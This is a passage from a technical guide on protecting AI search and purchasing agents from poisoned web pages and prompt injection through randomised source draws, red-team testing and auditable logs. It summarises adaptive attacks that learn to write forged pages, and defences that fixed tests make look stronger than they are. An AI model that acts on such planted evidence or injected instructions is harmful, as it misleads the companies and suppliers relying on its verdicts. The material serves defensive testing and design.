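(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The self-improving attack has the highest combined rate because it caused so many refusals, which Wang and colleagues had instructed the agents to give whenever their sources clearly contradicted one another. AuthChain got the agent to rely on false evidence at least about twice as often. A purchasing agent that refuses to decide can pass the case to a person. That takes time, and a competitor could provoke refusals to delay an honest supplier, but this is much less harmful than approving a fraud.

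The combined rate fell after the first round because the agent now had a description of the attacks. To isolate the effect of the improving attack, the researchers also ran tests with the defence held fixed. Qwen3-Max's accuracy on one question set fell from 25% to 20% to 15% over the three rounds. Accuracy was lower in the third round than in the first in all seven combinations tested this way, so a test that stops after one round will probably understate the danger.

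The attacker in this study had advantages that pre-positioning doesn't offer. The software wrote a forged page for each question after seeing the question and its correct answer, then added the page to the search results if it ranked highly enough. The search tool always returned the same results for the same query, and the language model had access to all the agent's steps. The results therefore show how quickly an attacker can learn to write convincing pages, but not how easily an attacker could reach an agent that draws its sources at random.

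Random draws should slow this kind of learning. If an attack works 3.2% of the time, an attacker who watches 20 runs has about an even chance of seeing no successes, which would leave them unable to tell an effective page from an ineffective one. The attempt may still be visible in a log as a page whose text changes soon after each rejection.

### Fixed test sets flatter defences

A designer who tests an agent against a standard collection of attacks learns only how it handles those attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading such tests can be for defences against prompt injection. Its system starts with known attack texts and shows a language model how often each one worked. The model proposes a reason, writes a new text and gets its score, for six rounds. The model has no access to the agent's internals and isn't told which defence is running. These limits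 are realistic, since a thief can count the payments that arrive without seeing the ones that fail.

They tested ten defences on five models. These are some of the success rates against agents running GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filters text) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (filters text) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI (filters text) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
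| DRIFT (restricts the agent's actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's protection failed more than a quarter of the time, although it looks perfect on the fixed attack alone. It also stopped the agents from completing a quarter to a half of the ordinary tasks they could otherwise do. CaMeL and ROPE, which track where each piece of information came from, gave much better protection, but CaMeL lowered performance on ordinary tasks more than any other defence on four of the five models.

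The attacks succeeded more often when the user left more to the agent. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user spelled out what to do, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions were on an outside page. A test of the purchasing agent should therefore include vague requests, such as "sort out a packaging supplier", as well as precise ones.

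AutoDojo plants instructions, not false evidence, but a designer can use the same loop to improve a fake review.

### A test procedure

A designer can run the following test with simulated search results, as in the WARP study, so that no false text reaches the real web.

1. **Tell the attacker everything except the draws.** The attacker gets the list of sources, the probabilities and the code, but not the seed. The test then doesn't depend on keeping the policy secret.
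2. **Set a budget.** Decide how many pages the attacker can poison and how many rounds they get. Repeat the test with a larger budget to see how quickly the protection fails.
3. **Let the attacker adapt.** After each round, the attacker sees what a real one would see, such as an approval or a rejection letter, and changes the pages. Keep the standard attacks in the comparison too. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one, partly because its texts had to differ from the ones it started with.
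4. **Measure on new runs.** Freeze the attacker's best pages, then test them with new questions and fresh draws. A page that scored best out of fifty was probably lucky as well as good.
5. **Repeat the test with a fixed seed.** Run it once with the attacker knowing the draws and once without. The version with known draws shows what protection would survive a leak, and the gap between that and the randomised agent shows how much depends on secrecy. Liu and Wei divide the robustness of image classifiers in the same way. The attacker also gets steadier feedback from a fixed-seed agent, so any pages that work well against it should go back into the randomised test.
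6. **Attack an undefended agent.** With no defence at all, the fixed attack in AutoDojo succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time. A near-zero result with a defence in place would have said almost nothing about the defence.
7. **Report harm per run and per deployment.** If the attack succeeds at rate r, give r, the expected number of errors in N runs (N × r), and the chance of at least one, 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. Multiply the expected number by what an error costs.

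The deployed agent must not use the same seed as the test. Wang and colleagues used 42, a popular choice among programmers, to make their experiments reproducible. If an agent went into service with that seed, an attacker could also reproduce its draws.

### How many runs a test needs

A small test can easily miss a serious weakness. An attack that succeeds 3.2% of the time has a 38% chance of failing in all 30 runs of a test.

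Suppose an attack fails in all of n independent runs. If its true success rate were r, the chance of that result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this chance drops to 5%, or roughly 3/n. With 300 runs, the limit is about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The table shows the limit when every attack fails in testing, and what that limit would mean for an agent that meets the planted pages 100 times.

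| Runs with no successful attack | Highest plausible rate per run | Chance of at least one success in 100 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Finding no successful attacks in 300 runs may be enough for the shopping assistant, but not for the company that could lose a large payment through one error, because there could still be a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 runs. At the two cents a run that Triedman quoted for the WARP tests, 30,000 runs would cost $600, though a larger model would cost more. If the attack succeeds three times in 300 runs, the estimated success rate is 1%, but the upper limit is about 2.6%.

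The designer can get more from each run by choosing the draws deliberately instead of waiting for rare ones, because the probability of each draw is already known. In the 20-source example, the agent draws two poisoned sources 21.7% of the time and three or more 3.2% of the time. The designer can force each kind of draw, measure how often the agent goes wrong, and weight the results by these probabilities. Suppose the agent always fails with three or more poisoned sources, and fails 10% of the time with two because the honest sources contained little information. The overall failure rate is then 3.2% + 0.1 × 21.7%, or about 5.4%, well above the 3.2% from counting majorities alone.

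These limits assume that the runs are independent. Thirty repeats of ten questions also make 300 runs, but if the agent resists the attack on one wording of a question, it will probably resist it on the next repeat too. Using 300 different questions, with a fresh draw for each, comes much closer to independence.

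## What unpredictability costs in reliability

Randomising an agent's sources makes the agent harder to attack but less dependable. In the three-source example, accuracy when nobody is attacking fell from 95% to 87.9%. The other drawbacks are easier to overlook because they often affect people who had no say in the decision to randomise.

| Cost | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse sources on some runs | The agent reads C instead of A and rejects a sound supplier | The supplier, and the company that relies on the verdict |
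| Different answers to the same question | The agent approves a supplier on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday | The employees who have to settle the difference |
| More searches and computation | The agent reads five sources instead of one | Whoever pays for the model, and users who have to wait |
| Faults that are harder to reproduce | The agent misreads one site, but only on runs that draw it | The engineers, and anyone the fault harms until they fix it |

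An agent that always reads A misjudges 5% of honest suppliers, but it gives the same verdict on a supplier however often the company asks. If it instead picks A, B or C at random for each check, the verdict can change. If the sources make mistakes independently and their pages stay the same, A and B disagree on 14% of suppliers, A and C on 23%, and B and C on 26%. Weighted by how often two checks would read each pair, these rates mean that two checks of the same supplier conflict 14% of the time.

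Randomness also makes faults harder to find. Suppose the agent draws five of 20 sources and fails only when it draws two particular ones together, which happens in 5.3% of runs. An engineer would have to repeat the check 43 times to have a 90% chance of seeing the fault, unless the company had recorded enough to replay the original run.

Unpredictable agents also take more runs to test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents on a set of 500 tasks. Detecting a two-point improvement in the share of tasks solved took about nine runs of the whole set, and detecting a one-point improvement took about 36. Any variation the designer adds will increase these numbers.

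### How much agents vary already

Agents vary from run to run even when nobody has designed them to. *RE-Searcher* (Fu, Mei et al., 2025) put 3,197 questions to several search agents twice. GPT-4o answered 8.32% of them correctly on one run and incorrectly on the other. Two small Qwen2.5 models with little training in using tools were much less stable, answering about as many questions correctly on only one run as on both. Training a Qwen2.5 model to state a goal for each search and check the results against it reduced the share it got right only once to 8.74%. Answers had to match the expected ones exactly, so these figures may count some differences in wording as changes, but they leave out questions that got two different wrong answers.

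*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined which kinds of variation are associated with mistakes. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each did 19 office tasks, such as looking up a contact and sending an email, ten times per task. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details passed to them, such as dates and search terms.

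Runs were correct 90.2% of the time where the sequence of tools was most stable, compared with 61.2% where it was less stable. Variation in the details had no clear relationship with correctness. An unstable sequence may not cause mistakes, because a hard task could produce both. The scoring also counted a run as wrong if it skipped a required tool, so part of the relationship comes from the scoring itself. Still, the difference is a reason to keep the agent's procedure fixed (draw the sources, read them, count the verdicts) and randomise only which sources it uses.

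Variation in the details may do more harm on the real web. Yagubyan's tools allowed some variation, so a search for "alice" could find the same contact as a search for "Alice". But Fu and colleagues found that adding, dropping or replacing one word in a web query often changed the results a great deal.

Newer models are still inconsistent from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task and scored each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Scores were low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Computation also varied widely between runs, which makes it hard to set a budget.

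A task the agent always fails also scores 1 on this measure, so an agent that reads the same poisoned page every time and always gives the attacker's answer would look perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues left attacks out of their study, so a designer who uses their measure should also report accuracy under attack.

An agent can reach different conclusions from identical evidence. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), three recent models analysed the same simulated financial data several times, and two runs reached different yes-or-no conclusions in 12% to 20% of cases. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that coding agents' results still varied with the temperature set to zero. A designer should therefore measure how often verdicts change when the sources are fixed, because randomising the sources is responsible only for the increase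 above that rate.

### Customers who ran the same scan twice

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe Inspectra, their AI system for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses in software). Two customers independently complained that repeating a scan on unchanged code gave a different number of findings. The model version hadn't changed either, and the team traced the difference to ordinary sampling.

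They explain it with a simple bound. Let L be the number of decisions that the model samples during a run, and let κ̄ be the highest probability that any one of them comes out the same way twice. The chance that two runs make all the same decisions is then at most

κ̄ᴸ

If κ̄ is 0.99 and a run involves 100 decisions, the chance is at most 37%. With 50 decisions, the limit rises to 61%.

Noumi and colleagues conclude that removing decisions matters exponentially more than making each one steadier. The formula doesn't support this, because halving the chance that a decision changes, from 1% to 0.5%, also raises the limit to 61%. They make a better practical argument that replacing a sampled decision with a fixed rule eliminates its variation, while lowering the temperature only reduces it.

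The bound applies to the route a run takes, and two routes can lead to the same result. If the purchasing agent draws five of 20 sources at random in each of two runs, the chance of getting the same five is 1 in 15,504. But if there is no attack and each source is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of five is right 99.1% of the time. The two runs therefore reach different verdicts at most 1.7% of the time.

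Noumi and colleagues recommend aiming for stable results in this sense. They suggest, among other steps, merging duplicate findings, sorting them in a fixed order, and taking severity ratings from a table instead of querying the model again. They haven't published measurements of how much these steps help. The purchasing agent could likewise use fixed categories and a fixed counting rule, and choose only its sources at random.

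### Why sampling variation is a poor substitute for a designed draw

Relying on the large variation agents already show is a poor way to make their sources unpredictable. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) show why in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*. They ran a research agent ten times on each of 20 questions, raising the temperature for one part of its work at a time. They scored how much the reports varied, from 0 if every run was the same to 1 if the runs had nothing in common.

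The average score was 0.76 for the findings in the reports but 0.44 for the pages cited. If two reports cite the same number of pages, a score of 0.44 means that they share 56% of them. The user gets reports that say quite different things, while an attacker who has poisoned a commonly cited page still has a good chance of reaching both. Variation in the step where the agent draws conclusions affected the reports most, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading a poisoned page. More variation also didn't reliably make the agent more accurate.

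The researchers chose a search tool that returns the same results for the same query, so citations may vary more on the live web. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes sending 100 queries to Google twice. The results differed noticeably even when the searches were almost simultaneous, and differed more when they were a week apart. In a second experiment by Zhai and colleagues, with a larger model and harder questions, the scores were 0.83 for findings and 0.62 for citations.

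Even then, the designer hasn't chosen how often the agent reads each page. One forum thread may come up in 70% of runs, and that figure may change whenever a company updates the model or the search engine. The designer also can't easily hold this variation fixed when a user repeats a question. A deliberate random draw lets the designer set the probabilities and keep the rest of the process steady.

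Zhai and colleagues also tested ways to make reports more consistent. Requiring the agent to write its summaries and conclusions in a fixed format cut the variation in answers from 0.62 to 0.44, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. The variation in citations fell only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.56. They then also had the agent propose several sets of queries and keep only the queries that appeared in every set. This cut the variation in answers further, to 0.38, and the variation in citations to 0.43, but accuracy stayed at 36%.

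The fixed format looks like the better choice for an agent under attack. Queries that appear in every set are also the ones an outsider is most likely to guess. With only 20 questions, the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but a fixed format is easy to try.

### Randomise where an attack would pay

Many of an agent's questions don't interest attackers. Suppose the purchasing agent handles 1,000 questions a month, and 200 of them ask whether a supplier is reliable. If drawing a source at random lowers accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, randomising every search adds 71 mistakes a month, while randomising only the supplier checks adds about 14.

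The designer can let the agent read its best source every time if no one would gain from a wrong answer, or if those who would gain cannot alter the sources. In a single supplier check, the agent might always take the registration number from a protected register but draw customer reviews at random.

A designer can easily misjudge whether an attacker has a motive to tamper with a source. For example, a thief could divert a delivery by changing a supplier's postal address, which seems like harmless information. When the designer can't rule out a motive, it is safer to judge the source by who can edit it.

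### Set a quality floor

A quality floor is the minimum accuracy a source needs to enter the pool. Raising it removes bad sources but leaves the agent fewer to choose from, so each remaining source becomes a better target for attackers.

Suppose the company has tested 20 review sites on suppliers whose reliability it now knows. Six sites were right 95% of the time, six 85%, and eight 70%. The agent picks one site from the pool at random, with equal probability, and an attacker can poison any four. Top-4 coverage is the chance that the agent reads one of those four.

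| Quality floor | Sites in the pool | Top-4 coverage | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy with the four best sites poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 67% | 95% | 32% |
| 85% | 12 | 33% | 90% | 58% |
| 70% | 20 | 20% | 82% | 63% |

Lowering the floor from 95% to 85% reduces accuracy by five points when nobody attacks and raises it by about 27 points under attack. Lowering the floor again to 70% reduces accuracy by another eight points when nobody attacks and raises it by less than five under attack. If mistakes about honest and dishonest suppliers are equally serious, the 12-site pool beats the six-site pool once about 16% of suppliers attack, but the 20-site pool beats the 12-site pool only if more than 63% do. Most companies that need to randomise would therefore be better off with the 12-site pool.

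Real accuracy figures are less exact. If the company tests a site on 50 past suppliers and finds it was right 85% of the time, the standard error is about five points, so the site's true accuracy could easily be slightly above or below the floor. The floor also doesn't account for who can edit a site, so the designer has to check that separately.

### Keep one draw per case

The agent can avoid many conflicting verdicts by using the same sources whenever it checks the same supplier. The method that combines a secret number with the supplier's name does this automatically. It also stops an employee from repeating a check until they get the verdict they want.

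The designer has to define what counts as the same case. A registration number identifies a supplier better than a name does. With names, "Smith Ltd" and "Smith Limited" would get separate draws, so a dishonest supplier could get another chance by changing the spelling. The company should also save the verdict, because the pages may change and the model may read even unchanged pages differently the second time.

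If the agent draws its sources only once per case, a repeated verdict is no longer extra evidence. An agent that has drawn bad sources will keep making the same mistake, so an appeal should go to a person or use a new set of sources.

Keeping the same draw indefinitely gives outsiders more time to discover it, but changing it often gives the attacker more chances to succeed. If each draw has the 3.2% risk of a poisoned majority from the 20-source example, and the pages stay poisoned, a company that redraws every quarter has a 12% chance of at least one poisoned majority in a year. If it redraws every week, the chance is 82%. For a supplier that the company checks regularly, a quarterly draw is more sensible than a weekly one, with an extra redraw if the list of sources leaks.

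### Combine several draws

Reading several sources and voting reduces the effect of any one bad source. With the 12-site pool, a vote of three raises accuracy from 90% to 97% when nobody attacks, and from 58% to 63% when the attacker poisons the four best sites. But with the six-site pool, it lowers accuracy under attack from 32% to 18%, because the attacker has poisoned most of the pool. Before adding a vote, the designer should check that the pool is too large for an attacker to poison most of it.

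When an agent takes a vote of five sources, the model can stop reading once three agree on approve or reject, because the other two can't change the result. If each source is right 90% of the time and they make mistakes independently, the model reads 3.3 sources on average, about a third less than reading all five. The agent can still download all five pages at once.

### When two people get different evidence

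Suppose two honest suppliers apply on the same day, and the agent reads A for one and C for the other. The second supplier is four times as likely to get a wrong verdict. The procedure treated them equally, since both had a 12% chance of an error before the draw, but that may not console a supplier that loses a contract because of C.

Using the same source for everyone can be unfair too. If A has few reviews of new firms, an agent that always reads A may repeatedly misjudge new firms. Choosing a source at random spreads the mistakes more widely, although it may also produce more of them.

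Unequal evidence is acceptable when the draw doesn't depend on who is asking, the sources are close in quality, and anyone who gets a bad result can easily have it checked. A shopping assistant that recommends headphones can usually meet these conditions. Unequal evidence is much harder to justify for a medical question or a decision about someone's benefits, where a person could suffer serious harm because the agent drew a weaker source. In those cases, the agent should read the best-protected sources for everyone, or read enough sources that the draw hardly affects the answer.

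Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable when it acts by itself than when a person checks its work. For example, an employee who sees that an agent rejected a supplier based on one weak review can look for more evidence before the supplier hears about it.

A shopping assistant could make one random draw of pages per question per day, so that two people who ask about the same headphones get answers from the same pages. Sharing a draw is a security risk, however, because a bad one would mislead everyone who asks that day.

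Suppliers competing for the same contract have a stronger claim to equal treatment, because an error about one affects the others. The agent should randomly choose one set of review sites to use for all the bidders, and do so after bidding closes so that nobody can tailor a bid or a fake review to those sites.

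## Keeping a randomised search auditable

A bidder that loses the contract may suspect that the company picked the review sites to suit a favourite. The company must be able to show an auditor that it didn't, without making the next draw easier to predict. It can do both if it keeps each draw secret until the agent has downloaded its pages, and can then prove that the draw was the one its rules required.

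Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) explain in *Accountable Algorithms* that ordinary randomness is hard to audit because any result the random process could have produced looks legitimate. If a decision depends on a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100, nobody can show that a result based on tails was improper. Their main example is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so even someone who had read the code carefully could not rerun the draw and get the same winners. Programming errors made the initial results of the 2012 lottery incorrect.

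An auditor can compare a log of many draws with the probabilities the company says it uses. If the purchasing agent is meant to read source A for 30.8% of suppliers but reads it for 36% of 1,000 suppliers, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. But a dishonest supplier may need only one rigged draw, which this comparison won't detect.

### Committing to a draw in advance

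A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and in practice nobody can find a second file that gives that string. The company can therefore choose a secret seed, give the auditor the seed's hash, and reveal the seed later. The auditor then hashes the revealed seed and checks that the result matches the hash the company gave earlier. This is a cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a document in a sealed envelope.

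The seed has to be a long random number. If it were a number from 1 to 20, anyone who saw the hash could try all 20 possibilities and find the one that matched.

The company should also commit to its rules before it knows which suppliers will apply. The rules include the list of sources, their probabilities and the code that makes the draw. The company can publish them, or publish only their hash and show the auditor the full version.

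### Redrawing until the result suits

A commitment stops the company from changing the seed afterwards, but not from choosing a convenient one beforehand. Suppose the supplier that poisoned four of the 20 sources has also bribed an employee who runs the agent. A random draw of five sources has only a 3.2% chance of a poisoned majority, but the employee can generate seeds until one produces that majority, which takes about 31 attempts on average and a fraction of a second. They can then commit to that seed and follow the rest of the procedure correctly.

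To prevent this, the draw can also depend on a number that nobody knew when the company made its commitment. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes such a scheme for choosing which airline passengers to search. Each morning the security agency would commit to a secret number, then roll dice in public and add the result to the secret number. The total, combined with a passenger's name, would decide whether officers searched that passenger. At the end of the day the agency would reveal its secret number so that passengers could check the decisions.

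Suppose, for example, that the company has to pick one source out of 20. It commits to the number 13, and a public draw then gives 11. The total is 24, and counting restarts at 1 after 20, so the agent reads source 4. An attacker who sees the 11 but not the 13 can't narrow down the choice. The employee who chose the 13 couldn't steer the result either, because the 11 hadn't been drawn yet.

Rolling dice for every supplier would be tedious, but there are automatic sources of public random numbers. NIST runs a "beacon" that publishes new ones every few minutes. Some people distrust it because the US National Security Agency very probably put a backdoor into an earlier NIST standard for generating random numbers. Kroll and colleagues recommend mixing several sources, including a secret value from the decision-maker, a value from a trusted third party and an identifier that the decision-maker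 can't change. The purchasing agent could use the supplier's registration number as the identifier.

An operator can still try to choose when to run the check. If the draw changes daily, an employee can postpone a supplier's check until a day that gives a poisoned majority. The company should register each case, and the time of its draw, before the public number appears. It should also number the cases so that nobody can discard an unwelcome run and claim it never happened.

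Anyone who has the seed can compute the draws for every supplier, so the company can't show it to one losing bidder without exposing the other suppliers' draws. A verifiable random function solves this. The company holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each supplier, it uses the secret key to compute a random-looking value and a proof. Anyone given both can use the public key to check that the value is the only correct one for that supplier, but can't compute any other supplier's value. The company could still try many keys and publish the one whose draws it prefers, so the draw also needs a public random number.

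### One supplier check from start to finish

Suppose the agent draws five of 20 sources for each supplier and keeps the same draw for a quarter. The company has already given the auditor the source list, the probabilities and the code.

1. **9:00.** The company generates a long secret seed and sends its hash to the auditor, who records the time.
2. **9:05.** It registers supplier 5521 as case 318, with a draw due at 9:10.
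3. **9:10.** The public random number appears. The software combines it with the seed and the registration number, and draws sources 3, 8, 11, 14 and 19.
4. **9:11.** The agent downloads all five pages at once, saves them exactly as it received them, and sends their hashes to the auditor.
5. **9:15.** The model reads each page separately. Three give "approve", one gives "reject" and one has no information, so the counting rule approves the supplier.
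6. **End of the quarter.** The company gives the auditor the seed and the log.

The auditor hashes the seed, recomputes the selection of the five sources, checks that the saved pages match their hashes, recounts the votes, and looks for gaps in the case numbers. If the company can't produce a seed that matches the hash, the auditor can tell that something is wrong but not what. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the failure and assume the worst about the missing information, which removes the incentive to lose an embarrassing seed.

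These checks show only that the company followed its own rules. If sources 3, 8 and 11 were poisoned, case 318 would pass every check even though its verdict was wrong.

The employee with access to the seed is also a weak point, because they can compute the draw as soon as the public number appears. Kroll and colleagues mention an employee of a US lottery association who installed software on the computer that made the draws and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. The one-minute gap between steps 3 and 4 leaves an accomplice little time to edit pages.

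### Election audits

Many US states already use a public random draw to check election results. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine a random sample of paper ballots. If the sample doesn't support the reported result strongly enough, they examine more, up to a full hand count. Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* that 16 states use the method. Texas began its first mandatory audit in November 2026 by rolling 20 ten-sided dice. Georgia also used 20 dice that month to start audits in 20 counties, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

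Fixing the records before drawing the random seed matters as much as the randomness itself. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), most counties upload hashed records of how the machines read each ballot on the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a die to create a seed of at least 20 digits, which determines the ballots that officials will examine. Because the records have already been uploaded, the counties can't correct only those for the selected ballots. The seed for the 2025 election was 54023377576816319259, and the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes the resulting selection as random and replicable.

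Colorado can publish its seed immediately because the records are already locked. A search agent can't prevent web pages from changing, so it has to keep its seed secret at least until it has saved the pages it retrieves.

The company's auditor can use Colorado's method to choose which runs to inspect. The company first commits to its complete log, and the auditor then uses public dice rolls to pick the sample. If the company knew in advance which runs the auditor would inspect, it could make sure those were in order. If somebody has tampered with 1% of the runs, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including at least one tampered run, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

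### Financial audits

A manager who has sat through five financial audits knows which warehouses the auditors visit and how large a payment has to be before they look at it, and could use that knowledge to hide fraud. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which covers fraud, therefore requires auditors to include "an element of unpredictability" in the nature, timing and extent of their tests. The revised version applies to audits of financial periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

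The auditing standard's examples of unpredictable tests include visiting sites unannounced, changing the sampling method, and testing accounts that would normally be too small to matter. Auditors use their professional judgement to decide how unpredictable to be. They don't have to use fixed probabilities or record a seed, so nobody can check afterwards whether a visit was unpredictable. But they do have to document their findings on fraud risks, their significant judgements and their conclusions, so they can still account for a test that they kept secret beforehand.

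Neither profession's rules show how much fraud unpredictability deters. The IAASB argues that people who know the usual procedures are better placed to conceal fraud, but gives no figures. Colorado has run its audits since 2017 and has never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system that didn't work as intended. That could mean that the audits discourage tampering, or that nobody would have tampered anyway. The case for detection is stronger, at least for elections, because it follows from the mathematics of random sampling. In Colorado's main type of audit, the chance of failing to correct a wrong statewide result can be at most 5%.

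### Why the seed does not reproduce the run

The auditor can recompute the draw exactly, but not the model's reading of the pages. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the output of commercial services varies even at temperature zero. At that setting, a language model always picks the highest-scoring candidate for each word, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

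The variation comes from rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total slightly. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* (msuiche) gives the example of 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰, which comes to 0 if the computer does the addition first but 0.1 if it does the subtraction first. To save time, a server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that changing batch sizes are the main reason answers vary on nearly all such services. A tiny change in the scores occasionally gives a different word the highest score, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

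A forum summary of the work, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes a test in which the researchers sent the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This fix slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program for running models, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so answers can be repeatable at higher temperatures too. A request for a repeatable answer can slow down other users of the same server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and total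 output fell by 56%.

Newer methods need less extra computation. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed, then checks it and redoes any part that fails, so the extra computation depends roughly on how many requests need repeatable answers. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the size and shape of each calculation, and processed 15% to 324% more text than the Thinking Machines approach with equally repeatable answers.

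Servers also save time by storing their work on the start of a prompt and reusing it when the same text comes up again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that this reuse, like batching, can lead to different answers, even when requests are sent one at a time to rule out any influence from other users. It also notes that SGLang's published speed tests had reuse switched off, so they don't show the full slowdown from making answers repeatable.

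A company that runs its own model can use these methods. A customer of a hosted service usually can't, and the provider may withdraw the model before an audit. Even a perfectly repeatable model wouldn't be enough to reproduce a search. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken* that fixing the seed doesn't stop web pages from changing or requests from timing out. They recommend saving each tool's output and replaying it.

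### What to store instead

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) raises the question of which parts of a system need to be deterministic to meet a particular governance requirement, and what the drawbacks would be. In the purchasing agent, only the draw and the vote count need to be deterministic, and both are short programs that run identically on any computer. The company can store a record of everything else.

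| What the company stores | What the auditor can do | How exact the check is |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, public random number, source list and code | Recompute the draw | Exact |
| Every query and its full search results, with times | See which pages the agent could have opened | Exact for the record, but a new search may differ |
| Every page as the agent received it | Read the same evidence | Exact |
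| The full prompt, model version, settings and answer for each source | Have the model read the page again | Approximate |
| Each source's category and the counting rule | Recount the vote | Exact |

For the approximate check, the auditor can have the model read a saved page ten times. If the log has "approve" and all ten new readings give "reject", somebody may have altered the log or the provider may have changed the model. One or two disagreements in ten would be ordinary variation.

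The saved pages need little storage. If each page takes one megabyte, 200 supplier checks a month with five pages each come to about one gigabyte. Protecting the log is harder. Kroll and colleagues note that intruders often rewrite logs to hide what they did, which is why sensitive logs often go to a separate, restricted system. The company can also include the hash of the previous entry in each new one and send the latest hash to the auditor every day. Anyone who changed an old entry would then have to change all the later ones to keep the hashes consistent, and the new hashes would not match those the auditor holds. The log must also stay confidential, because it shows which sources the agent drew.

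Some companies will be legally required to keep such logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 15 requires these systems to perform consistently and to resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate their output, including through inputs designed to cause mistakes, which arguably include poisoned pages. None of these articles requires a system to give identical answers every time, so a randomised search could comply if its accuracy is stable.

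The high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants and assessing benefit claims. An agent that vets companies as suppliers would probably fall outside it. The requirements for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so a company would need to check the current legal text for the date.

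### The case for a fixed, published search

Under these safeguards, the people affected have to trust an auditor they may never meet. If the search is fixed and published instead, a rejected applicant can check the same sources and point out a mistake. Medical researchers who review all the studies of a treatment similarly publish their search terms and databases, so that other researchers can find out why a search missed an important trial.

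Even a sound randomised procedure can fail to convince people. Radcliffe reports that after Texas announced its audit, the podcaster Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a hand count of every ballot. But a random sample can give strong evidence about a race with a 12-point margin, and Texas can order a full count if the sample raises doubts. Similarly, an explanation of hash functions may not persuade someone who has just been refused a benefit.

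A published search also gives attackers a list of pages to poison, so it suits decisions that can be based on sources outsiders can't edit. An official register of licensed doctors may qualify, but customer review sites won't.

When the protected sources don't contain everything a decision needs, the designer can combine the two approaches, as financial auditors do. The fraud standard requires auditors to test certain accounting entries made at the end of every reporting period. Managers know these tests are coming, but auditors also run unpredictable ones. An agent that assesses benefit claims could likewise base its decision on a published list of protected sources, then check a few others at random. If the random check found a contradiction, the agent would pass the claim to a person, who would have to show the claimant the new evidence before using it against them.
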